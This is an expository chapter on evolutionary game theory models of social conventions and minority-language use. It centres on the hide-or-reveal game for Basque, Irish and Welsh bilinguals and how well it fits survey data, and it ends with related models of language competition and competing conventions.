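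These cases support the claim that people who stood to gain drove the changes, often ahead of the law. They are weaker evidence for the role of group size. The plague also made labour scarce, which would have improved peasants' terms in any case. Churches and civil rights organisations coordinated many of the protests in the South, whereas in the model people deviate independently. Both sides in the model also get a payoff of zero when they fail to agree, which leaves out the violence and legal penalties that black Southerners risked by breaking the seating rules.

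Small customs can be unequal in the same way. *The Evolution of Egalitarian Sociolinguistic Conventions* (Naidu, Hwang and Bowles, 2017) examines familiar and formal pronouns such as the French *tu* and *vous*. Using them to mark status remained the norm in many Indo-European languages for at least 500 years, despite repeated challenges from egalitarian speakers. In the published 2024 version of their theory, Hwang and colleagues find that a convention of low wages, set by employers with market power, can withstand deviations by workers.

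### Speaking differently on purpose

In bargaining, groups behave differently because the difference settles who gets what. Groups can also value being different. In Helbing and Johansson's beach example, where nobody gains from being different, the two groups usually end up with one shared norm. Separate customs survive only if the groups have similar power and start with similar shares of members following their own group's preference.

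Kauhanen (2020), in *Replicator–mutator dynamics of linguistic convergence and divergence*, adds a reward for differing from the other group. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the shares of two groups that use a certain pronunciation. Its payoff in group 1 is

$$f_1=x_1+\sigma\,x_1(1-x_2).$$

The first term rewards speaking like one's own group. The second, with strength $\sigma$, rewards a pronunciation that the other group avoids, in proportion to how established it is in one's own group. Speakers also mishear or mispronounce, so each variant turns into the other at a rate $\mu$.

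With $\sigma=1$ and $\mu$ above about 0.29, errors lead both groups to use the two variants equally often. At $\mu=0.25$, the only stable states are those in which the groups favour different variants. At $\mu=0.13$, states in which both groups favour the same variant are also stable.

Kauhanen compares this with Penelope Eckert's study of a Michigan high school in the 1980s. Its students divided into "jocks", whose social life revolved around school activities, and "burnouts", who disliked school. Many students had begun to pronounce the vowel in *cut* further back in the mouth. Burnouts did so 59% of the time and jocks 43%. Kauhanen uses experiments on how often listeners confuse these vowels to estimate $\mu$ at 0.23, which is low enough for divergent states to be stable at any positive $\sigma$.

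The model fits the pattern better than it fits the numbers. At $\mu=0.23$, the smallest gap it can produce is about 36% against 64%, which is wider than the observed gap. It can produce the observed gap if $\mu$ is raised to 0.25 and $\sigma$ is around 0.1. That value of $\sigma$ would mean that students cared about ten times as much about matching their own group as about differing from the other.

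The two-group model also cannot explain why burnouts led the change, since an outcome in which jocks lead is equally stable. Kauhanen therefore adds adults as a third group that mostly keeps the older pronunciation, and assumes that burnouts want to differ from adults more than jocks do. In simulations, burnouts then reliably lead, but only when $\sigma$ is above roughly 3. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier value of 0.1, and nobody has measured $\sigma$ directly or recorded how the adults spoke. The model also requires students to tell jocks from burnouts before anyone speaks, which students this age can usually do from clothes.

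## The hide-or-reveal game: bilinguals who meet strangers

Strangers often cannot tell which group the other person belongs to. A Basque speaker who walks into a shop in Bilbao may not know whether the person behind the counter speaks Basque too. She may have to switch to Spanish if she opens in Basque, but if she opens in Spanish, two Basque speakers may hold the whole conversation in a language neither prefers. Iriberri and Uriarte (2012) modeled this choice as a game in *Minority language and the stability of bilingual equilibria* and found that some bilinguals reveal that they speak the minority language while others hide it.

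### The setting

Uriarte and Sperlich developed the model into the Language Use Game, called the hide-or-reveal game here. It describes places like the Basque Country, Ireland and Wales, where everyone speaks a majority language and some people also speak a second official language. The two languages are so different that both people in a conversation have to use the same one. This excludes Catalonia, where most people understand both Catalan and Spanish.

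A share $a < 1/2$ of the population is bilingual. Bilinguals know $a$ from media reports of language surveys, but they don't know whether a particular stranger is bilingual. *The economics of minority language use* (Sperlich and Uriarte, 2019) gives several reasons why people in cities don't know this, although everyone in a small village would. Accents no longer help much, since Basque speakers in Spain speak Spanish with the same accent as their monolingual neighbours. Appearance is a poor guide too, because the children of immigrants learn Basque at school. People who learned it at school may also feel that they are not authentic speakers and hide that they speak it.

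A bilingual has two strategies:

- **Reveal:** show from the start that you speak the minority language, and use it with every bilingual you meet.
- **Hide:** speak the majority language, and switch only if the other person uses the minority language.

Uriarte and Sperlich modelled Reveal on language activists. Hide is the more common habit, followed by people who think it impolite to address a stranger in Basque. *Economic theory and minority language* (Uriarte and Sperlich, 2016) describes a similar habit of answering in whatever language the other person uses, and argues that bilinguals fail to coordinate on the minority language because this habit spreads among them.

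A conversation in the minority language pays a bilingual $m$, and one in the majority language pays $n$, which is less. A bilingual who reveals to a monolingual has to switch, and the frustration costs her $c$. Her payoff therefore depends on whom she meets:

| Partner | Reveal | Hide |
|---|---|---|
| Bilingual who reveals | $m$ | $m$ |
| Bilingual who hides | $m$ | $n$ |
| Monolingual | $n-c$ | $n$ |

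A bilingual must choose whether to reveal that she is bilingual before she knows her partner's type. If she knew it, she could reveal to another bilingual, since that never does worse than hiding, and hide from a monolingual, since revealing would always do worse.

For simplicity, the model assumes that people speak the minority language either well or not at all. *Proficiency, attitude and conventions in minority languages* (2015) lets proficiency vary by degree.

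### Why only some bilinguals reveal

Let $r$ be the share of bilinguals who reveal. The choice makes no difference when the partner is a bilingual who reveals, because the pair will use the minority language anyway. It matters in the other two cases. With probability $a(1-r)$ the partner is a bilingual who hides, and revealing gains $m-n$. With probability $1-a$ the partner is a monolingual, and revealing loses $c$. On average, revealing therefore out-earns hiding by

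$$a(1-r)(m-n)-(1-a)c.$$

This falls as $r$ rises. When more bilinguals reveal, each has less reason to do so, because two bilinguals who meet will speak the minority language if either of them reveals.

With Reveal as action 1, the two gains from matching are

$$g_1=-(1-a)c,\qquad g_2=(1-a)c-a(m-n).$$

The first is the advantage of revealing when all other bilinguals reveal, and it is always negative. The second is the advantage of hiding when all other bilinguals hide, and it is negative as long as $c$ is less than $a(m-n)/(1-a)$, which Uriarte and Sperlich assume. Because both are then negative, this is an anti-coordination game.

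Patriarca, Castelló and colleagues (2012), in *Modeling two-language competition dynamics*, identify the hide-or-reveal game as a form of Hawk-Dove, with Reveal as Dove and Hide as Hawk. The one difference is that a Dove earns more against another Dove than against a Hawk, whereas a revealer earns the same whether other bilinguals reveal or hide, because both speak the minority language with her.

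Under the replicator dynamics, the share who reveal changes at the rate

$$\frac{dr}{dt}=r(1-r)\,[\,a(m-n)(1-r)-(1-a)c\,].$$

It stops changing when the bracket is zero, which happens at

$$r^*=1-\frac{(1-a)c}{a(m-n)}.$$

This equals $g_2/(g_1+g_2)$, the general formula for a mixed equilibrium. Revealing has the higher payoff and spreads when the share of revealers is below $r^*$, and hiding does when the share is above it. Every population that contains both revealers and hiders therefore moves to $r^*$, which is also the game's only ESS. Sperlich and Uriarte assume that each bilingual either always reveals or always hides, so $r^*$ is the share of bilinguals who reveal, not how often each one does.

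### A worked example

Suppose that 30% of people are bilingual, that $m=5$ and $n=2$, and that revealing to a monolingual reduces the payoff by 1. A bilingual who reveals earns 5 in the 30% of meetings that are with other bilinguals and 1 in the rest, for an average of 2.2. A bilingual who hides earns an average of $0.3\times5+0.7\times2=2.9$ if all other bilinguals reveal, and 2 if they all hide.

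| | Other bilinguals reveal | Other bilinguals hide |
|---|---|---|
| **Reveal** | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| **Hide** | 2.9 | 2 |

The equilibrium is at $r^*=1-0.7/0.9=2/9$, so about 22% of bilinguals reveal. A hider then earns $2+0.9\times2/9$, which is also 2.2.

When two bilinguals meet, both hide with probability $(7/9)^2$, so about 60% of these conversations take place in the majority language even though both speakers prefer the minority one. Sperlich and Uriarte note that two bilinguals are more likely to use the majority language than the minority one whenever $r^*$ is below about 0.293.

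In a laboratory experiment described in *Experimental Economics Meets Language Choice*, Barañano Mentxaka, Kovářík and Uriarte Ayo found failures of this kind. When types were private, two people who could use the minority language and preferred it often failed to do so. This was more common when the minority was smaller, which fits the model. They also found that behaviour depended on participants' linguistic situation in real life, and that the people on whom a language's survival most depends had acquired habits that reduce its use. A model in which every bilingual has the same payoffs cannot explain these differences in behaviour.

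### When nobody reveals

The equilibrium share is above zero only if $a(m-n)$ exceeds $(1-a)c$, or equivalently if

$$a>\frac{c}{c+m-n}.$$

In the example, the threshold is 25%. If the share of bilinguals is below that, a stranger is so likely to be monolingual that hiding is better whatever other bilinguals do. Revealing then dies out, even though every bilingual prefers the minority language. Uriarte and Sperlich's theorem that some bilinguals will keep revealing depends on their assumption about $c$, which rules this case out.

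Just above the threshold, small changes in the number of bilinguals have large effects. The table uses the example's payoffs and varies only $a$.

| Bilingual share of population | Bilinguals who reveal | Meetings of two bilinguals held in the majority language | All meetings held in the minority language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 26% | 5% | 90% | 0.7% |
| 30% | 22% | 60% | 3.6% |
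| 40% | 50% | 25% | 12% |
| 45% | 59% | 17% | 17% |

When the bilingual share rises from 30% to 40%, use of the minority language more than triples. If bilinguals always recognised each other, it would rise only from 9% to 16% of meetings.

These figures assume that payoffs stay the same as the language spreads. Sperlich and Uriarte found that a version with fixed payoffs fits survey data badly. In their 2021 version, both $m$ and $c$ fall as bilinguals become more common in a locality. Where few people speak Basque, conversations in it are a rare pleasure, and some speakers set up clubs to have them. Where most people speak it, using it is ordinary and an occasional switch to Spanish hardly matters. As the local share of bilinguals approaches the level at which they would consider the language safe, $m$ approaches $n$ and $c$ approaches zero.

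These assumptions do not determine whether bilinguals reveal more in places with more bilinguals. Suppose that in one town 30% of people are bilingual, the advantage of the minority language is 3 and the frustration cost is 1, while in another town 40% are bilingual, the advantage is 1 and the cost is 0.6. Then 22% of bilinguals would reveal in the first town, but only 10% in the second. The result depends on whether the advantage or the cost falls faster as the share of bilinguals rises, which can only be determined from data.

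Sperlich and Uriarte also suggest that hiding could keep spreading as bilinguals imitate each other, until the habit reaches families and friends, who know each other's types. But in the game itself, revealing becomes more rewarding as more people hide, so continued spread needs some further mechanism. For example, bilinguals who rarely use the language might lose their fluency. If that reduced the bilingual share from 30% to below 25%, the last revealers would stop too.

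### What would be best for bilinguals

The equilibrium is not the division that bilinguals would choose as a group. The calculation that follows is new here and does not come from the papers on the game, though it uses only their payoffs. If a share $r$ of bilinguals reveal, the average bilingual earns

$$W(r)=n+a(m-n)\,[1-(1-r)^2]-(1-a)c\,r.$$

The middle term is the gain from conversations in the minority language, which two bilinguals have unless both hide. The last term is the cost of revealing to monolinguals. The average is highest when

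$$1-r=\frac{(1-a)c}{2a(m-n)}=\frac{1-r^*}{2},$$

so the best share of hiders is half the equilibrium share. In the example, that means 39% hiding instead of 78%, or $r=0.61$. Only 15% of meetings between two bilinguals would then use the majority language, and the average payoff would be about 2.34 instead of 2.2.

The factor of two arises because a revealer who meets a hider gains $m-n$ for herself and the same for the hider, but counts only her own gain when she chooses. The better division would not last, because with 61% revealing, revealers would still earn 2.2 while hiders would earn 2.55, so more people would hide.

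At the equilibrium, every bilingual earns what she would earn if all of them revealed. A revealer gets 2.2 in either case, and a hider at equilibrium gets the same as a revealer. Bilinguals therefore gain nothing on average by hiding, even though it keeps their language out of most of their conversations with each other.

With these payoffs, when bilinguals make up about 14% to 25% of the population, none of them reveal, although they would be better off if some did. At 20%, their average payoff would be highest if a third of them revealed, but it would rise only from 2 to about 2.07.

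Uriarte and Sperlich mention that a monolingual may feel uncomfortable admitting that she doesn't speak the language, but their payoffs leave this out. Suppose that she loses $d$ each time. The share of hiders that maximizes everyone's combined payoff is then $(1-a)(c+d)/[2a(m-n)]$. If her discomfort equals the bilingual's frustration, so that $d=c$, this is the equilibrium share. If her discomfort is greater, too many bilinguals reveal at equilibrium. The case for encouraging bilinguals to reveal therefore depends partly on how much discomfort monolinguals feel.

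### Badges, signs and roles

Bilinguals benefit from hiding only because types are private. Patriarca and colleagues note that if everyone could see who was bilingual, bilinguals would speak the minority language with each other and the majority language only with monolinguals. Nobody would bear the frustration cost, and in the example each bilingual would get a payoff of 2.9 instead of 2.2.

Welsh speakers can reveal their type by wearing a badge with the word *Cymraeg* (the Welsh language). There are also badges for learners, lanyards and email footers. Sperlich and Uriarte thought badges would be too politically controversial in the Basque Country, though signs showing that staff speak Basque are fairly common in shops, banks and public buildings there.

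Adding badges to the game shows why this matters. A bilingual who sees a badge can safely open in the minority language, so the wearer gets the benefit of revealing without having to test strangers herself and risk the frustration cost. Suppose that wearing the badge instead lowers her payoff by $k$ per meeting, because it is a nuisance or draws hostile remarks. By the same reasoning as before, the share of bilinguals who don't wear one settles at $k/[a(m-n)]$.

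With $k=0.1$, about 11% go without a badge, and barely 1% of meetings between two bilinguals use the majority language. With $k=0.7$, wearing the badge is as much of a burden as revealing is on average, and 78% go without, the same as the share who hid before. A voluntary badge scheme can therefore work, but only if wearing the badge is a small burden. It may achieve little where wearing one counts as a political statement.

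Other policies work by changing the payoffs. Sperlich and Uriarte propose polite phrases that bilinguals could use to signal that they would like to speak the minority language, and equally friendly replies for monolinguals. If this halved the frustration cost in the example, 61% of bilinguals would reveal instead of 22%.

Visible roles would help even if types stayed private. Suppose customers always reveal and shopkeepers always hide. A customer who hid would earn 2 instead of 2.2, and a shopkeeper who revealed would earn 2.2 instead of 2.9, so neither has a reason to change. A bilingual customer and a bilingual shopkeeper would always speak the minority language, and only the customer would risk the frustration. Someone who is equally often in each role would earn 2.55 on average, more than under any mix of revealing and hiding in a population without roles. The reverse rule, in which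 shopkeepers reveal and customers hide, would work just as well.

The published model excludes such rules by assuming that a person's position does not affect her choice. That assumption is reasonable for strangers in the street but less so for customers and shopkeepers.

### Is the divided state a convention?

Uriarte and Sperlich call the division between revealers and hiders a linguistic convention because it is an ESS and, in social settings, an ESS is a convention. The first premise follows from their assumptions, and they cite Jörgen Weibull's 1995 textbook on evolutionary game theory for the second. Patriarca and colleagues also treat ESSs and conventions as equivalent.

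The second premise has some support. *Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values* (2020) says that a Nash equilibrium is commonly interpreted as a convention that a large population reaches by playing similar games repeatedly and learning from experience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sugden analyses conventions as systems of evolutionarily stable strategies.

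But an ESS is not always a convention. When only 20% of people are bilingual, universal hiding is an ESS, yet it is not a convention because no one's reason for hiding is that she expects others to hide. The same is true of universal defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Lewis's five clauses are more demanding, and the divided state has trouble with most of them.

| Lewis's clause | In the divided state |
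|---|---|
| Everyone follows the regularity | Only if each bilingual randomises; not if some always reveal and others always hide |
| Each counts on the others to follow it | Possible, if people know the shares |
| All rank the outcomes in roughly the same way | Partly: both bilinguals prefer the minority language, but each would rather the other took the risk |
| Each prefers that the last person follow it too | No: hiders would gain if that person always revealed |
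| There is a rival regularity that would have served | No: no other division is stable |

The failure of the fifth clause is the least decisive because Miller, as noted earlier, denied that a convention needs an alternative. *Measuring Conventionality* (O'Connor 2020) proposes a measure of how far a solution could have been otherwise. By that measure, the shares in the example are hardly arbitrary, since every mixed starting point leads to 22%. Which people become the revealers is arbitrary, but nobody needs to know who they are or adjust to it.

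Lewis's fourth clause is a greater obstacle. Drivers want other drivers to keep to the usual side, but no bilingual benefits when another one keeps hiding. The rule that customers reveal and shopkeepers hide comes closer to meeting Lewis's definition. Nobody would be better off if one person broke it, so it is a coordination equilibrium. But it fails the fourth clause because a customer who reveals doesn't care whether the shopkeeper hides. Catching rabbits in Lewis's version of the stag hunt fails for the same reason.

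Economists do not require people to want others to conform, but Young's formal definition requires more than one equilibrium. Between two particular people, the hide-or-reveal game has three equilibria: the mixture, and two in which one person reveals and the other hides. In a single population without roles, only the mixture remains. Young adds in *Social Norms* that norms impose uniform behaviour within a group, which the divided state does not do.

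Others exclude mixed equilibria more directly. *Convention for One* identifies Lewis's conventions with pure equilibria, including those in which people do different things, as dance partners do. *On Sustainable Equilibria* (2020) reports a similar judgement by Roger Myerson about the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two people want to be together but prefer different places. He concluded that both pure equilibria could persist as norms in some society, but the mixed one could not.

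The hide-or-reveal game between two people has the same pattern of equilibria, two strict and one mixed, so Myerson's view counts against calling the mixture a norm. But it is a weaker objection when people have no roles, because they then cannot follow either pure equilibrium. Myerson also rejected evolutionary stability as a general test because some games have no evolutionarily stable strategy.

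A convention, as defined in the first section, is a pattern that each agent follows because it expects the others to. The divided state is more accurately called a stable division, because the more bilinguals a bilingual expects to reveal, the better it is for her to hide. The rules for customers and shopkeepers would be conventions in the economists' sense, because each side acts on what it expects from the other, and the opposite rule would work equally well.

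The classification affects whether a temporary campaign can change behaviour permanently. If a campaign persuaded well over half of drivers to switch sides of the road, the rest would follow even after it ended. The hide-or-reveal game has no such tipping point. If a campaign in the example got 90% of bilinguals to reveal and then ended, the replicator equation implies that the share would fall to 50% after about 5 units of time and to 30% after about 11. A lasting increase would require different payoffs, more bilinguals, or some way for them to recognise each other or to know who should speak first.

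## Does the model match how minority languages are used?

The hide-or-reveal game implies that a minority language can stay little used even while schools keep producing new speakers. Uriarte and Sperlich tested the game in 2021 on surveys of Basque, Irish and Welsh. Their equation fits most of the data closely, but this is weak evidence that bilinguals hide that they are bilingual.

### What the surveys measure

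The research organisation Soziolinguistika Klusterra measures the street use of Basque about every five years by sending observers along set routes through towns. They listen to people's conversations unnoticed and note which language is used. Street use is the share of these people whose conversation is in Basque.

The figures for Irish and Welsh are self-reported. The Irish census asks people whether they can speak Irish and how often they do, and two postal surveys asked similar questions in Wales. Daily use is the share of the whole population who say they use the language every day.

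| Language | Year | Share who speak it | Street use (Basque) or daily use (Irish, Welsh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 1993 | 22.3% | 11.8% |
| | 1996 | 24.4% | 13.0% |
| | 2001 | 25.4% | 13.3% |
| | 2006 | 25.7% | 13.7% |
| | 2011 | 27.0% | 13.2% |
| | 2016 | 28.4% | 12.6% |
| Irish | 1996 | 41.1% | 10.2% |
| | 2002 | 41.9% | 9.1% |
| | 2006 | 40.8% | 2.1% |
| | 2011 | 40.6% | 2.1% |
| Welsh | 2005 | 20.8% | 13.0% |
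| | 2014 | 19.0% | 13.0% |

Between 1993 and 2016, the share of people who speak Basque rose by 6.1 percentage points, but street use rose by only 0.8.

The apparent collapse in daily use of Irish after 2002 is probably due largely to a change of definition. The census did not clearly define daily use as use outside the education system until 2006, so earlier figures may include pupils who spoke Irish only in class. Daily use hardly changed from 2006 to 2011. Even so, only about 5% of people who said they could speak Irish in 2011 used it daily, compared with about two thirds of Welsh speakers in 2014.

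### Why national averages mislead

Suppose that people met at random in pairs and bilinguals always spoke the minority language with each other. If a share $a$ of the population were bilingual, street use would be $a^2$. Uriarte and Sperlich compare this benchmark with street use in two imaginary towns, one five times as large as the other.

| | Bilinguals | Street use | Benchmark $a^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
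| Small town | 80% | 50% | 64% |
| Large town | 20% | 2% | 4% |
| Both together | 30% | 10% | 9% |

Bilinguals in both towns use the minority language less than they could, but they appear to use it at every opportunity when the two towns' figures are combined. The average doesn't account for the many bilinguals who live in the small town, where they often meet each other.

The real national figures have the same problem. In 2016, 28.4% of people spoke Basque, which gives a benchmark of 8.1%, well below the 12.6% that observers recorded. Uriarte and Sperlich therefore fitted their model to local data. Their 2019 version used 53 to 175 Basque municipalities, depending on the year, about 180 to 200 Irish electoral areas and 22 Welsh local authorities.

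### From revealing to a predicted rate of use

The game gives $r^*$, the share of bilinguals who reveal at equilibrium, but no survey measures it. To predict daily use, Uriarte and Sperlich assume that bilinguals who reveal will report using the language every day and those who hide will not. Predicted daily use is then $c_0\,a\,r^*$, with $c_0$ close to 1. The assumption is strong because someone who speaks Welsh with her family every day but hides it from strangers would also count as a daily user.

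For street use, they start from random pairs. Two bilinguals speak the minority language unless both hide, so its share of conversations is $a^2(2r^*-r^{*2})$. But people in the street are often with friends or family, and language activists are especially likely to know each other. The formula therefore becomes

$$c_1a^2(2r^*-c_2r^{*2}).$$

The constant $c_1$ scales use up or down, and a $c_2$ below 1 gives extra weight to meetings between two revealers. Uriarte and Sperlich tried several values of $c_2$ and chose zero, which counts these meetings twice, because it fitted the data very well. In the earlier example, where 30% of people are bilingual and 22% of bilinguals reveal, setting $c_2$ to zero raises predicted street use from 3.6% to 4% if $c_1$ is 1.

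The remaining step is to let $r^*$ vary between towns. Statistical tests rejected constant payoffs for all the data, so Sperlich and Uriarte used the varying payoffs described in the last section. Their formulas for the payoffs give

$$r^*(a)=\beta_1(1-a)(a^{\beta_3}-a)^{\beta_2-1}.$$

Here $a^{\beta_3}$ is the share of bilinguals at which local speakers would consider the language safe. The parameter $\beta_2$ controls how the net benefit of revealing changes as a town approaches that share, and $\beta_1$ sets the scale. Predicted street use is then

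$$B\,a^2(1-a)(a^{\beta_3}-a)^{\beta_2-1},$$

and predicted daily use has $a$ in place of $a^2$. For each language and year, the researchers estimated $B$, $\beta_2$ and $\beta_3$.

$B$ combines $\beta_1$ with $c_0$ or $c_1$, and the data cannot separate them, so the estimates don't show how many bilinguals reveal their type. The same street use could result if bilinguals seldom meet but most reveal their type, or if they often meet but few reveal it.

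### How closely the curves fit

Uriarte and Sperlich compared each fitted curve with a nonparametric one, a smooth line through the data that assumes no particular formula. They simulated new data from the model to draw a 90% confidence band around its curve. The nonparametric curve lies inside the band most of the time.

The 2019 version also reports a formal test of the distance between the two curves. A low p-value means such a large distance would be unlikely if the model were correct. For Basque, the p-value is above 0.4 in four of the six years, but 0.054 for 2006 and 0.003 for 2016. The Irish values are 0.055, 0.032 and 0.095, and the Welsh values are 0.075 and 0.080. The test rejects the model in two of the eleven cases at the usual 5% level and in seven at the 10% level, including every Irish and Welsh case.

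Sperlich and Uriarte trace the worst Basque result, and part of the worst Irish one, to places where about half the population is bilingual. The curve of language use bends there in a way that their formula does not reproduce.

### What the fitted Basque curve implies

A more serious problem is that the parameter estimates leave the fitted curve close to $a^2$. For Basque in 2016, Sperlich and Uriarte report $B=1.10$, $\beta_2=0.008$ and $\beta_3=0.001$. Because $\beta_3$ is so small, $a^{\beta_3}$ is almost 1, so the two factors after $a^2$ nearly cancel and the equation becomes roughly $1.1\,a^2$. In all six survey years, the fitted curve stays between about 0.9 and 1.2 times $a^2$ in places where 20% to 80% of people are bilingual.

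But $a^2$ is the level of use expected if people paired at random and no bilingual hid, so that any two bilinguals who met spoke Basque. The fitted curve is close to that level. Bilinguals may still be hiding, because Basque-speaking friends and families spend time together, which would push use above $a^2$ if nobody hid. To estimate how much bilinguals hide, researchers would need to know how often they meet each other, but the street surveys do not record which people in a Spanish conversation could have spoken Basque.

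Street conversations also often involve more than two people. In the 2021 street survey (Altuna Zumeta, Iñarra Arregi and Basurto Arruti, 2022, *Measurement of the street use of languages*), observers heard 603,497 people in 215,396 conversations, an average of 2.8 people per conversation. One person who doesn't speak Basque is enough to move a conversation into Spanish. In a town where 80% of people are bilingual, a random pair will both be bilingual 64% of the time, but a random group of three will all be bilingual only 51% of the time. A comparison with pairs can therefore make bilinguals seem to hide more than they do.

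The 2019 version derives the same street-use curve from a different assumption. It assumes that people who reveal start half of their conversations, and do so in Basque. In the other half, they answer in whatever language the other person uses. Predicted street use is then $a^2r^*$, which fits better than the formula for people who always reveal. But Sperlich and Uriarte keep the $r^*$ they derived for people who always reveal.

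These two assumptions conflict. If revealing meant opening in Basque only when starting a conversation, it would out-earn hiding by

$$\tfrac12\,[\,a(m-n)-(1-a)c\,],$$

where $m-n$ is the advantage of speaking Basque and $c$ the frustration cost. The share of bilinguals who reveal has dropped out, because switching from hiding to revealing now makes Basque more likely by one half whichever kind of bilingual the partner is. Under Uriarte and Sperlich's own assumption about the frustration cost, the expression is positive. Everyone would then reveal, and there would be no stable division between revealers and hiders.

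Uriarte and Sperlich report that their findings did not change when they allowed for non-random meetings or relaxed the assumption that types are private. This makes the curve more robust, but it also means the good fit is not evidence that types are private. They acknowledge that other theories could produce similar results.

The Welsh estimates fit the model better. The curve for 2004–06 implies that about half of Welsh speakers use the language daily where they make up a fifth of the population, and more than 80% where they make up two thirds. A rising share of revealers would produce this pattern, but so would people having more chances to speak Welsh when more of their neighbours speak it.

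### Are hidden types the reason?

If private types were the main obstacle, bilinguals should use Basque more with people they know than with strangers. *Use Basque as much as or more than Spanish* (2023), from the Basque statistics office Eustat, gives 2021 figures for people aged 16 and over in the Basque Autonomous Community. The share who used Basque at least as much as Spanish was 19.9% at home, 22.2% with friends, 26.8% with co-workers and 27.4% with local government staff.

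This is not the pattern we would expect from the model, though the comparison is imperfect. People without jobs have no co-workers, for example, and the signs in public offices may help, as the model implies. But uncertainty about types cannot explain why Basque speakers use Spanish with friends who they know speak Basque. Some of the low use among friends may come from groups that include someone who doesn't speak Basque.

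The 2021 street survey found Basque use at 12.6%, the same as in 2016. This could mean that the population was at a stable equilibrium, or that opposite changes in different places cancelled out. Over the previous five years, street use fell most noticeably in the most Basque-speaking areas.

Uriarte and Sperlich had already seen this decline in the earlier data. In the coastal town of Bermeo, street use of Basque fell from 60% in 2006 to 34% in 2016, while the share of bilinguals in towns like it stayed roughly constant. They suggest that people in such places feel Basque is safe, become indifferent between the languages and start mixing them. This is possible, but the street surveys have no category for mixed conversations. The model also did not predict the fall, because it has a new set of parameters for each survey year.

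Altuna Zumeta and colleagues note that most young Basque speakers now learn Basque at school as a second language, and that many find it easier to express themselves in Spanish or French. The game assumes that bilinguals speak both languages about equally well and prefer Basque. In Bilbao, the share of people who speak Basque rose from 9.6% in 1997 to 24.3% in 2011, while its use on the street fell from 4.5% in 1997 to 2.5% in 2016. Use may have fallen because more bilinguals hide that they speak Basque, or because more of them are more comfortable in Spanish.

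Habits also depend on the setting. In the 2021 survey, adults spoke two to three times as much Basque when children took part in the conversation. This may be partly because parents of young children are more likely to know Basque, but it also fits a custom of using the language with children. The layout of streets and squares may matter too. Berria's *Hizkuntza ohituren azterketa; auzoka, plazaka, kaleka* (2026) reports on a study of how town planning affects language habits in five towns.

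### Models of competing languages

The best-known rival model explains how many people speak a language, not how often bilinguals use it. Abrams and Strogatz (2003), in *Modelling the dynamics of language death*, assume that everyone speaks only one of two languages and that people switch towards the one with more speakers and higher status. Let $x$ be the share who speak the first language and $s$ its status relative to the other, between 0 and 1. Up to a constant that sets the speed, their fitted model is

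$$\frac{dx}{dt}=x(1-x)\,[\,s\,x^{\gamma-1}-(1-s)(1-x)^{\gamma-1}\,].$$

The model has the form of the replicator equation. When $\gamma$ is greater than 1, a language becomes more attractive as more people speak it, so the model behaves like a coordination game and one language always dies out.

Abrams and Strogatz fitted the model to data from 42 regions of Peru, Bolivia, Scotland, Wales, Ireland and Alsace-Lorraine, and found an average $\gamma$ of about 1.31. At that value, a language with a status of 0.4 survives only if it starts with more than about 79% of the population. According to the review *Modeling the life and death of competing languages* (2017), the two languages could coexist if $\gamma$ were below 1, but estimates from the data are consistently above 1.

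This model explains long declines better than the hide-or-reveal game, which takes the number of bilinguals as given. But it has no bilinguals, so it cannot explain why two people who both speak Basque use Spanish. Later models added them, such as Mira's model of Galician and Spanish in *Interlinguistic similarity and language death dynamics*. Mira thought leaving bilinguals out was more plausible for languages as different as Welsh and English. Yet Uriarte and Sperlich study language pairs that are this different, and almost all Basque speakers also speak Spanish or French.

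The models also differ on status. Abrams and Strogatz argue that policy, education and advertising can save a language by raising its status, and when their model is extended so that status responds in this way, it has a stable bilingual state. Growth in the number of Basque speakers is consistent with this. Uriarte and Sperlich consider status irrelevant in the places they study, because both languages are official and bilinguals value them equally. But official recognition does not make two languages equally useful. Altuna Zumeta and colleagues point out that people can do everything they need to in Spanish or French, while some everyday tasks are impossible in Basque.

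*Why multilingual, and how to keep it* (Wu, 2020) models language use with both competition and public support. Competition favours the more widely used language, as in Abrams and Strogatz's model, while support becomes more valuable as a language becomes rarer. If the support is strong enough, both languages survive. In one example, the first language has three times the status of the second, and use settles at 83% for the first and 17% for the second.

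Coexistence in this model depends on the assumption that support favours whichever language is declining. Wu ran simulations but did not fit the combined model to any real population, and noted that its parameters would be hard to estimate. The model therefore shows that public support could keep two languages in use, but not how much support Basque, Irish or Welsh would need.

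## When preferences differ and cannot be seen

The bilinguals in the hide-or-reveal game all prefer the same language and disagree only about who should risk using it first. In many populations, people also prefer different conventions. Most results on how a convention takes over assume that agents have almost identical preferences, as Pęski (2024) notes. Several economists have dropped that assumption and studied what happens when people cannot tell which convention a stranger prefers.

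### Two groups with opposed favourites

*Competing conventions* (Neary, 2012) introduced the simplest case, the Language Game, which Lim and Neary's students later played in Hong Kong. Despite its name, it differs from the game about bilinguals. Group A favours *a*, group B favours *b*, and a pair that fails to match earns nothing. Each agent plays one action against everybody, so knowing a partner's group would not help.

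The population is in equilibrium when everyone plays *a* or everyone plays *b*. A divided equilibrium, in which each group plays its favourite and pairs from different groups fail to match, can exist only if the smaller group's preference is strong enough.

Suppose there are 12 A's and 8 B's. An A earns 6 from matching on *a* and 4 from matching on *b*. A B has a stronger preference, earning 9 from matching on *b* and 1 from matching on *a*. An A therefore does better with *a* if at least 8 of the other 19 people play it, while a B does better with *a* only if at least 18 do. All three equilibria exist. Everyone can play *a*, everyone can play *b*, or each type can play the action it prefers. In each period, some agents chosen at random switch to their best reply, and occasionally one makes a mistake.

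If everyone plays *a* and two A's play *b* by mistake, every B does better with *b*. The population can then move to the divided state, from which four more mistakes by A's bring everyone to *b*. Leaving *b* takes eight mistakes, so *b* is the lasting convention, although most people prefer *a*.

Suppose the A's instead care as much as the B's, earning 9 from *a* and 1 from *b*. Two mistakes are then enough to end either uniform convention, but it takes six to leave the divided state. Each group therefore keeps its favourite in the long run, and about half of all meetings fail.

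A larger group can also prevail over one with stronger preferences. With the original payoffs but 18 A's and only 2 B's, the B's do better to play *a* once all the A's do, so the divided equilibrium disappears. It takes ten mistakes to move everyone from *a* to *b* and eight to move everyone back, so *a* lasts. Neary finds that a group never does worse when it grows, or revises its behaviour faster, relative to the other group.

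These results depend on what kind of mistakes people make. In one of Lim and Neary's games, 15 people mildly prefer *a* and 5 strongly prefer *b*. The 15 prevail in the long run if all mistakes are equally likely, but the 5 prevail if mistakes that lower a person's payoff more are less likely.

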